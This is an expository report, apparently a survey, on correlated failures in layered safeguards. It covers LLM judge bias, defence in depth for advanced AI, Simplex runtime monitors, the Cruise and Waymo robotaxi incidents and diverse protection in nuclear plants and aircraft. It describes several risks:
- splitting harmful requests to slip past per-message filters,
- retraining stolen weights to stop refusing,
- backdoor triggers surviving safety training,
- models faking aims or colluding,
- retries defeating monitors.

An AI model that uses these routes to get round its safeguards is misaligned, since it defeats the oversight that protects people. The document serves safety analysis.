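A team of different Claude models was less accurate on average than the team of Opus 5.5 copies, but its members failed together slightly less often. All three of its observers were wrong at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for the copies. Most of the shared errors in the experiment occurred because some teammates were hard for every model to read, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs would predict. The Opus 5.5 copies still failed together about 1.7 times as often as this shared difficulty explained.

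The experiment used one game and 250 transcripts, so its percentages will not carry over to other tasks. But Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern in people. In three collections of human judgements, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Among volunteer forecasters, those who saw each other's forecasts were wrong together about 15% more often than forecasters from different teams. Those who had only received the same training were not wrong together any more often than forecasters from different teams. It may help to collect each model's answer before showing it the others'.

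Correlated errors are not always harmful. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. A system that fails only when both are wrong will fail 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if their errors are identical. But a system that needs both to be right, as when one plans a task and the other carries it out, will fail 36% of the time with independent errors and only 20% with identical ones.

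### Models as judges

A judge model that relies on its own knowledge cannot recognise mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by grading each model against another model's answers instead of the official ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 60%, with both right on 56% and both wrong on 16%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts another 9.6% of the answers. The weaker model then scores 65.6%, more than five points above its real accuracy. Judges in the experiment consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They also underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. This is a serious limitation for using today's models to supervise more capable ones.

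Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models for bias, using answers from 39 other models to 8,707 questions. The judges read free-text answers and decided from their own knowledge whether each was right. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

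Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good model will both resemble a good judge and deserve a high score. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. Using a judge from outside the group being tested is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

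AI judges can do better when they have a reliable answer to compare against. In one part of the Colombian study, GPT-5.4 graded anonymised answers, including its own, against answers written by experts. A legal team that graded a sample of the same answers ranked the models in nearly the same order. GPT-5.4 graded more harshly than the team overall, and more harshly still on its own answers, so there was no sign that it favoured itself. It was a poor substitute for the lawyers in judging usefulness, rating 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while they rated 41.8% useful. The reference answers probably account for much of the difference from Goel and colleagues' result, since a judge that has one does not need legal knowledge of its own. But such answers take expert time to write, and a model in everyday use receives questions for which nobody has written one.

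*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much two models' failures overlap when one writes software and the other reviews it. A tester divides the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. If the reviewer misses 60% of the writer's flaws but 20% of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 3. If the writer introduces a flaw in 5% of tasks, 3% of tasks will then pass review with a flaw, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. The test needs known flaws, so it measures overlap only for the kinds of flaw that somebody has collected.

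### Choosing models that differ

A designer can respond to correlated errors by choosing panel members whose errors overlap less. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent, and proposes a different method for when they are not. The method starts with the most informative single model, then at each step adds the model that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide.

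The new method was tested on true-or-false versions of medical and general knowledge questions. On the medical questions, picking the five most accurate of twelve models produced a panel with several from OpenAI. The new method chose two from OpenAI and one each from three other developers.

| Questions | Panel size | Error, most accurate models | Error, less similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% |
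| General knowledge | 6 | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The gain is real but small, about one fewer error in every twenty. In one run, the best single model on the medical questions had an error rate of 16.9%, so five carefully chosen models did only slightly better than one. A rival method pursued diversity too hard. It penalised any resemblance between models, which brought in weak ones, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The more successful method needs a large set of questions with known answers, and its choice of models will be right only if models overlap on future questions in much the same way.

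Turkmen and colleagues also explain why larger panels stop improving. In their mathematical description, every model has a hidden score on each question and makes an error when the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all the models, because some questions are harder for everyone. If each model has error rate p and the hidden scores have correlation r, then even an unlimited panel with the best possible voting rule has an error rate of

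Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 20% and r at 0.55, the average correlation on the medical questions, the floor is about 13%. Reducing r to 0.3 would lower it to about 6%. This r measures the hidden scores, so it cannot go into the formula for effective votes, which uses the correlation between the errors themselves.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model on the weaker one's answers. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike, because the weaker model had learned different things and had more to contribute.

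Ghanem points out that models from different suppliers may still share much of their training data, an ancestor or their instructions. He recommends adding checks that work differently, such as programs that search code for known errors, automated tests with unusual inputs, and mathematical proofs. These do not share a language model's tendencies, but each detects only certain faults, and none helps if the specification itself is wrong. Ghanem also makes the broader claim that AI systems that write, defend and attack software will tend to fail together, but he says this hypothesis is still untested.

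### Layered safeguards for advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI also use several safeguards on one model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and monitor how people use it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the aim is that harm occurs only if every layer fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, recommends it because each safeguard has known weaknesses. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report counts society's precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as a further layer, but notes little concrete evidence of how well most of these work against AI risks.

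Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Several filters that each examine one message at a time may all miss a request that a user has split into harmless-looking steps. If a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are released or stolen, several safeguards can fail at once. Anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Screening DNA orders would still work because it does not depend on who controls the model.

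Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far such overlap extends to alignment techniques, the methods meant to make an AI system want or do what people intend. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both cite defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. Defence in depth is attractive because the failure probabilities of independent techniques multiply. In their example, ten independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability one in ten billion.

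They examine seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the result will surpass the supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
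- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

Their table lists seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot accept the cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
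| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
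| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques easiest to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) are all exposed to five of the seven conditions, so Dung and Mai think that relying on them alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because for every condition except the last, the table shows at least one of the two as not exposed. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice for the most capable models, or that the two can be combined.

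Some experimental evidence supports the concern about overlap. Hubinger and colleagues, whom Dung and Mai cite, found that several standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The researchers had planted the trigger deliberately, so the result shows that the layers can share a weakness, but not how often such a fault would arise by itself.

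The table is based on argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Other experts might fill it in differently, and the paper is not fully consistent. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which are among the layers most likely to differ from training methods. Like any list of failure modes, it can show an overlap only in conditions that someone thought of.

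The table also gives no probabilities, and two techniques exposed to the same condition will not necessarily fail at the same time. Suppose a condition arises with probability 0.1, and each of three techniques then fails with probability 0.5, independently of the others. One technique alone fails with probability 0.05, while all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5³, or 0.0125. The extra layers cut the risk to a quarter, which may well make them worth adding. But someone who ignored the shared condition and cubed 0.05 would get 0.000125, underestimating the risk a hundredfold.

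This supports using layers even when they are partly correlated, and Dung and Mai also prefer several techniques to one. It also affects which layer to add next. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of dangerous cases. A second one also misses 10% overall, but it misses 80% of the cases that get past the first, so 8% get past both. If the second safeguard were instead a cruder one that misses 30% of cases, whether or not the first catches them, only 3% would get past both. A developer who tests each safeguard separately would probably reject the cruder one, because on its own it misses three times as many cases.

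## Monitors, safe states and people behind an AI component

A crude safeguard can be especially useful behind an AI model that drives a car or balances a robot. Engineers can analyse a short program far more thoroughly than a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Many designs therefore let a simple program overrule the network, and keep a person available to handle whatever the program cannot.

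### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the normal work. Here it is a neural network, and the design treats it as untrustworthy.
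- The safe controller uses simple, well-understood methods. It may be able to do little more than stop the machine.
- The runtime monitor decides which of the two is in control.

The decision depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still bring the machine to safety. A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, and the network proposes a command.
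2. The monitor checks whether the state is inside the recoverable region, with some margin.
3. If it is, the machine carries out the network's command.
4. If it is not, the monitor disconnects the network and the safe controller takes over.
5. Once the state is well inside the region again, the monitor reconnects the network. A wider margin for reconnecting than for disconnecting stops the system from flipping back and forth, which could make the machine unstable.

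Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and its safe controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the gap is still at least 44 metres.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the network is driving towards the obstacle. The cause could be a bug, a strange camera image or an attacker, so nobody has to list the network's faults in advance. But the designer does have to know how well the car brakes. On ice, where the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 44 metres switches much too late.

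For some machines, engineers can calculate the recoverable region by finding a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls while the safe controller is running. If the equations describe the machine correctly, the calculated region lies inside the true one, so the monitor switches a little early. Nesti and colleagues used this method to keep a pendulum balanced upright. For a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they instead set limits by hand on things such as speed and distance from obstacles.

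Their design also keeps the parts from interfering with each other. The network runs under a large general-purpose operating system, which has variable delays and more points to attack. The monitor and the safe controller run separately, so the safe controller can take over even if the network's output is late or missing. In tests on the pendulum and the rover, the fallback handled the network's unsafe behaviour. But both halves run on one chip, so a failure of the chip or its power supply would stop both.

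In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same architecture, Simplex, for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Simplex suits these models because its guarantee does not depend on the kind of controller it supervises.

### What the guarantee requires

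*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. Any action the monitor approves must be safe. The car must start in a set of states where the safe controller always has a safe action that keeps the car within the set. The safety software must also be operating under the conditions for which the other assumptions hold.

The proof is short because the car carries out either an action that the monitor approved or the safe controller's own action, and both are safe by assumption. The proof does not depend on the quality of the network. Everything the designers need to foresee must therefore be covered by the assumptions, and the proof cannot show that these hold on a particular road.

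An earlier design from the same line of work, Perception Simplex, shows how specific such assumptions can be. It uses a classical program to find obstacles in the readings of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Take k as 0.01 and b as 0.1 metres, which are invented values. An obstacle half a metre tall is then certain to be detected within 40 metres. With the brakes and delay of the earlier example, the car can stop in that distance from about 68 km/h. For a person lying on the road, 0.25 metres high, detection is certain only within 15 metres, and the highest safe speed falls to about 41 km/h. A designer who thinks only of obstacles at least half a metre tall will let the car drive too fast for a person on the ground,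 and the mathematics will be correct throughout.

Perception Simplex detects obstacles but does not identify them, and its only response is a full stop. As a result, it can stop unnecessarily even when the network is working well. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce these stops. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the network the limit that the action broke, and the network can propose another action before the safe controller takes over. The safety layer can also use the network's information about lane boundaries. Safety standards normally forbid this because nobody can verify the network's output.

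Bansal and colleagues allow it under conditions on how information flows. A lane detector counts as independent of an obstacle detector if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same sensors. This keeps one detector from passing its mistakes to the other, but both can still fail from a common cause. Low sun might blind a camera that both detectors use, so that the network misses an obstacle and the lane detector misjudges the lane. The safety layer then finds the obstacle by lidar but wrongly places it outside the car's lane. Anyone who adopts the design needs to check for such cases separately.

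Letting the network try again can also weaken a monitor whose check involves chance. In a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the authors consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. Suppose that every available action is dangerous, and the network keeps proposing new ones until the monitor approves one. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that a dangerous action gets through in ten attempts is

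1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a monitor wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, a network that makes 50 dangerous attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved. The network does not have to be malicious, since many AI systems routinely generate several candidates and use whichever passes. Retries add no risk if the monitor's errors always coincide. However the errors are related, the probability for ten attempts cannot exceed 10 × 5%, or 50%. A designer who limits the network to ten attempts can therefore keep the total at or below 5% by testing each one at a 0.5% error rate. Wan and colleagues propose a more general remedy, controlling the probability that the set of approved actions contains a dangerous one.

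They also prove a limit on what any monitor can do with incomplete information. Suppose that an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Let δ measure how differently the monitor's readings behave in the two states, from 0 if it cannot distinguish them at all to 1 if it always can. The monitor approves the action in the dangerous state with probability at most α. Its probability of approving the action in the safe state can be higher by no more than δ. If the system is useful only when the monitor approves the safe action with probability at least 1 − β, then 1 − β cannot exceed α + δ, which is the same as

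α + β + δ ≥ 1

With α at 5% and readings that look identical in both states, β is at least 95%, so the monitor must refuse the action almost every time it would have been harmless. With δ at 0.3, it must still refuse in at least 65% of harmless cases. No rule using the same readings can do better than these limits, so the designer has to give the monitor more information or accept the refusals.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

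Some machines are too complicated for anyone to calculate the recoverable region, so engineers train a second neural network to estimate it. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a humanoid robot. This monitor predicts whether a balancing program could steady the robot within three seconds, and must trigger that program before a fall becomes unavoidable.

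Learned monitors tend to overestimate the safety of states that were missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained another program to push a simulated robot into unfamiliar positions, ran the robot's balancing program from there and added the results to the training data. If the monitor's uncertainty about a state remains high, it treats that state as unrecoverable. They report much better coverage and accuracy than earlier methods, and the monitor worked on a real robot without further training.

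A system that treats uncertainty as danger needs a detector for unfamiliar input, usually called an out-of-distribution detector. It may use the network's confidence, or measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Another method trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a warning. None of these methods checks whether the answer is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a mistake, just as AI judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

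A detector can also misjudge which inputs are unfamiliar. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then used them to calculate how probable new images were. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. A detector that flagged improbable images would have let the house numbers through.

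Researchers often test a detector by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and counting how many it sorts correctly. A detector that scores well on this test can still miss most of the network's failures. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the network fails on 30 of these and on 99 (1%) of the others. The detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones, whether or not the network's answer is right. It catches 27 of the 30 failures on unfamiliar inputs but only about one of the 99 on familiar ones, so it misses 78% of the failures overall.

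The designer needs the miss rate on cases where the network fails. Like coverage, it is an average over known and new types of failure. If 10% of failures are of a new type, and a monitor built from known ones misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

or 12.5%, although a test on known failures would give 5%. If 30% of failures are new, the rate is 27.5%. Halving the miss rate on known failures would reduce the 12.5% only to about 10%, while halving it on new ones would reduce it to 8.5%.

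A developer cannot test a monitor directly on types of failure that nobody has seen. A partial solution is to leave one known type out of the monitor's training, test the monitor on it, and repeat this for each type. This is probably more realistic than testing on familiar types, but a new failure may still differ more from the known types than they differ from each other.

Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If a car checks its input once a second and 0.1% of checks give a false alarm, it has 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real failure. A car cannot make an emergency stop each time, so a designer may let it slow down or send a question to a person instead. If every false alarm from 1,000 cars sent a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the questions would keep 30 people busy all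 the time.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Even a monitor that triggers at the right moment needs a safe state that suits the situation. Developers of driverless cars call this state the minimal risk condition. Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the name implies the lowest possible risk, but the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

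Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the cars responded to a collision. The software chose a response based on who was involved, how severe the impact seemed and which part of the car it affected. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

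Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. The car had lost track of the woman just before it hit her, and its own body blocked much of the lidar's view at such close range. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. So the car had the information needed to distinguish the two situations, but the software that chose the response did not use it. Cruise named a map error as a contributing factor, because the software had not recognised that the car was already in the outermost lane.

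A much simpler check, which needed no information about what was under the car, ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin. The car detected that it was not moving normally and slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The engineering investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the pullover ran as its designers intended, but they had designed it for a car with nobody underneath. Cruise later estimated, from driving records and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day could have one every 100 to 1,000 days.

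Cruise also said that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Koopman disagrees, citing the engineering report's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Either way, the pullover was a separate mistake that made her injuries worse.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed how it detected collisions, so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Koopman recommends a broader rule, that after any collision a car should wait briefly for a remote employee before moving. This would protect a person under the car even if the software misclassified the impact. He suspects that earlier public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged the automatic pullover. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of a federal investigation, Cruise had ceased business operations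 by January 2025.

### People as the last fallback

A person can prevent a system's action only if the system waits for an answer before it acts. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could intervene, and they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, with sound and slightly delayed video, but by then it was already pulling over.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate, and expect them to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

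People are badly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over when it fails. They find it hard to keep watching closely when almost nothing happens, and after a sudden takeover they need time to work out what is going on. Their skill at the task fades without practice, and the better the automation, the less often they practise. A fault that the automation can't handle is also likely to be unusual, so the person needs more skill than the normal task ever required. The copilots of Air France flight 447 took over under almost exactly these conditions. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work and simulator training, but she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

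Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. Bainbridge's argument gives some reason to doubt that a driver would have prevented the impact, since the driver would have had to stay alert through many uneventful hours. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Preventing the dragging would have been easier, because a driver who had just felt the car hit somebody would not have needed to notice a subtle sign.

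Remote assistance doesn't require an employee to watch a car continuously. The employee responds only when a car sends a request, so one person can serve many cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that staff at Waymo, a robotaxi company, answer questions from the driving software in particular situations. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, the connection holds and somebody is free to answer.

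The number of operators busy at any time is

number of cars × time per request / time between requests

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each sends a request every two hours that takes an operator 30 seconds to answer. That keeps about four operators busy. Now suppose something unusual happens across the city, and each car sends a request every ten minutes that takes a minute to answer. The company then needs 100 operators.

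A staff of 20 is almost five times what the company needs on a normal day, but in this emergency it can answer only 20 requests a minute. If each car drives for nine minutes between one answer and its next request, and waits where it is until an operator replies, then eventually about 180 cars are driving at any time and 20 are being helped. The other 800 are standing still, and each waits about 40 minutes for an answer. A few people can serve so many cars on a normal day because the requests are nearly independent, but in an emergency they have a common cause.

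### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote assistance faced such an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from that month, says that the company introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

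Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because the outage had also cut power at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

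The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software mostly handled them well. Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, a figure that almost certainly counts stops instead of cars. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or almost two per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) also reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in roughly 60.

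Some of the stops did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to spend time moving another car, and a third blocked a fire engine's route to a separate fire. A city bus or tram was delayed 41 minutes behind a stopped car. Staying still would have been the safe choice in the Cruise case, but here it delayed people who needed help.

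The city also had its own fallback, a Waymo telephone line for emergency services, but the surge in requests slowed answers there too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The same surge therefore slowed two human fallbacks that had looked separate. There had been a warning in June 2025, when five calls during another emergency brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

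At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. To calculate how large a surge of requests these assistants could handle, outsiders would also need to know how many were on duty and how long each request took. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

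Waymo has since made two main changes. It can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the requests about dark signals that caused the backlog. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often the remote staff had been correcting their decisions. Waymo has also added an alert for a sudden rise in these requests, so that it can respond sooner. That could have helped in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., when many cars were still on the streets.

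Both changes concern dark signals. An earthquake might block roads while the signals still work, or disable the mobile network so that requests would not reach the staff and the alert would not go off. SFMTA asks regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Exercises can reveal problems that do not depend on the type of disaster, such as a telephone line that nobody answers or a fleet that takes hours to clear from the streets.

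## Designs that depend less on foresight

Some designs can help even when nobody predicted the specific failure. They respond to an effect, such as heat or lost pressure, regardless of its cause, or they limit how far a failure can spread. They still depend on predictions, but broader ones than a list of faults.

### Separation and functional diversity

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the foam seal caught fire. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, and one reactor lost its emergency core cooling systems. The NRC later required plants to separate the cables of redundant shutdown equipment, for example with a wall that resists fire for three hours, however the fire starts.

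Distance protects against any cause that affects a small enough area. The surviving generator at Fukushima stood on higher ground than most of the others. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that the company's zones share no power supply and are far enough apart to protect against lightning, tornadoes and earthquakes. But distance does not protect against a mistake that is already in every copy or reaches them all through a network. The two UK flight-plan systems were in different rooms, but the same plan stopped both.

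Functional diversity means doing the same job by different physical principles. If two pressure sensors from different makers are fed by the same pipe, a blockage can make both give a wrong reading, but a thermometer is unaffected. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes nuclear protection systems whose channels measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Channels can also act differently, one by dropping control rods into the reactor and another by adding a neutron-absorbing substance. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the aim is a low or negative covariance, so that one channel is unlikely to fail in the situations where the other is likely to.

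The service record of systems with diverse designs is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of their safety came from diversity. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown for very many hours with apparently no critical failure where diversity was in use. Measuring two different quantities also gives no protection if engineers derived both alarm limits from the same wrong theory of the plant.

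A diverse channel can also be correct but have no effect. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The unit measured fuel independently, but its warning reached the crew only if the computers it was supposed to check were judged to have failed.

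### Protection that needs no power or signal

Passive safety goes further by removing the need to detect anything. On a train with automatic air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If a coupling breaks, the pressure drops and a valve on each carriage applies the brakes with air stored on board. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in if the power fails.

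Some reactors also reduce their own power as they heat up. In April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested this on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. They disabled the automatic shutdown and cut power to the cooling pumps while the reactor was at full power. The core heated and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down before anything was damaged. Later that day they removed the reactor's means of getting rid of its heat, with the same result. The expansion would have slowed the reaction just as well if a flood or a software error had stopped the pumps. But this was a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium, so the tests don't show that a large reactor of another type would behave the same way.

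Many systems that engineers call passive still contain a part that has to move. Reactor 1 at Fukushima had an isolation condenser, in which steam rose into a pipe running through a tank of water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. It needed no pump, but it did have valves. Its designers had worried that a broken pipe would drain the reactor, so the control logic closed the valves if it lost power and could no longer detect a break. When the flood cut the battery power, the logic signalled the valves to close, although the reactor needed them open, and the condenser did little to cool it afterwards.

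Natural forces are also weak compared with pumps, so a little trapped gas or an unexpected resistance in a pipe can stop the flow. And a passive device usually protects against only one kind of effect. Falling control rods, for example, stop the chain reaction but do not remove the heat that the fuel continues to produce, which melted the cores at Fukushima.

### A second channel that may be perfect

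A simple backup can also make a system's reliability easier to calculate. Littlewood worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British reactor with two protection systems, either of which could shut it down. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other was hard-wired, did much less and did not depend on software. It was so simple that someone could reasonably claim it had no design faults.

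Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby define B as perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it is in use. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. There are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | System works | System works |
| A fails | System works | System may fail |

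Only the last case can harm anyone. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B

With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

The last step replaces P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) with p_A. This works because whether B is perfect was settled when the engineers finished building it and does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that B contains a fault therefore gives no information about whether today's demand is hard for A. The same step would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands. An imperfect B may well fail on exactly the demands that defeat A, but the pessimistic assumption already allows for that.

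The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities, and the owner of a reactor cannot tell which one applies to that reactor. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect, so that design faults in A can never cause the system to fail. If B is flawed, which has a 1% chance, the system could be no better than A alone, failing once in 1,000 demands.

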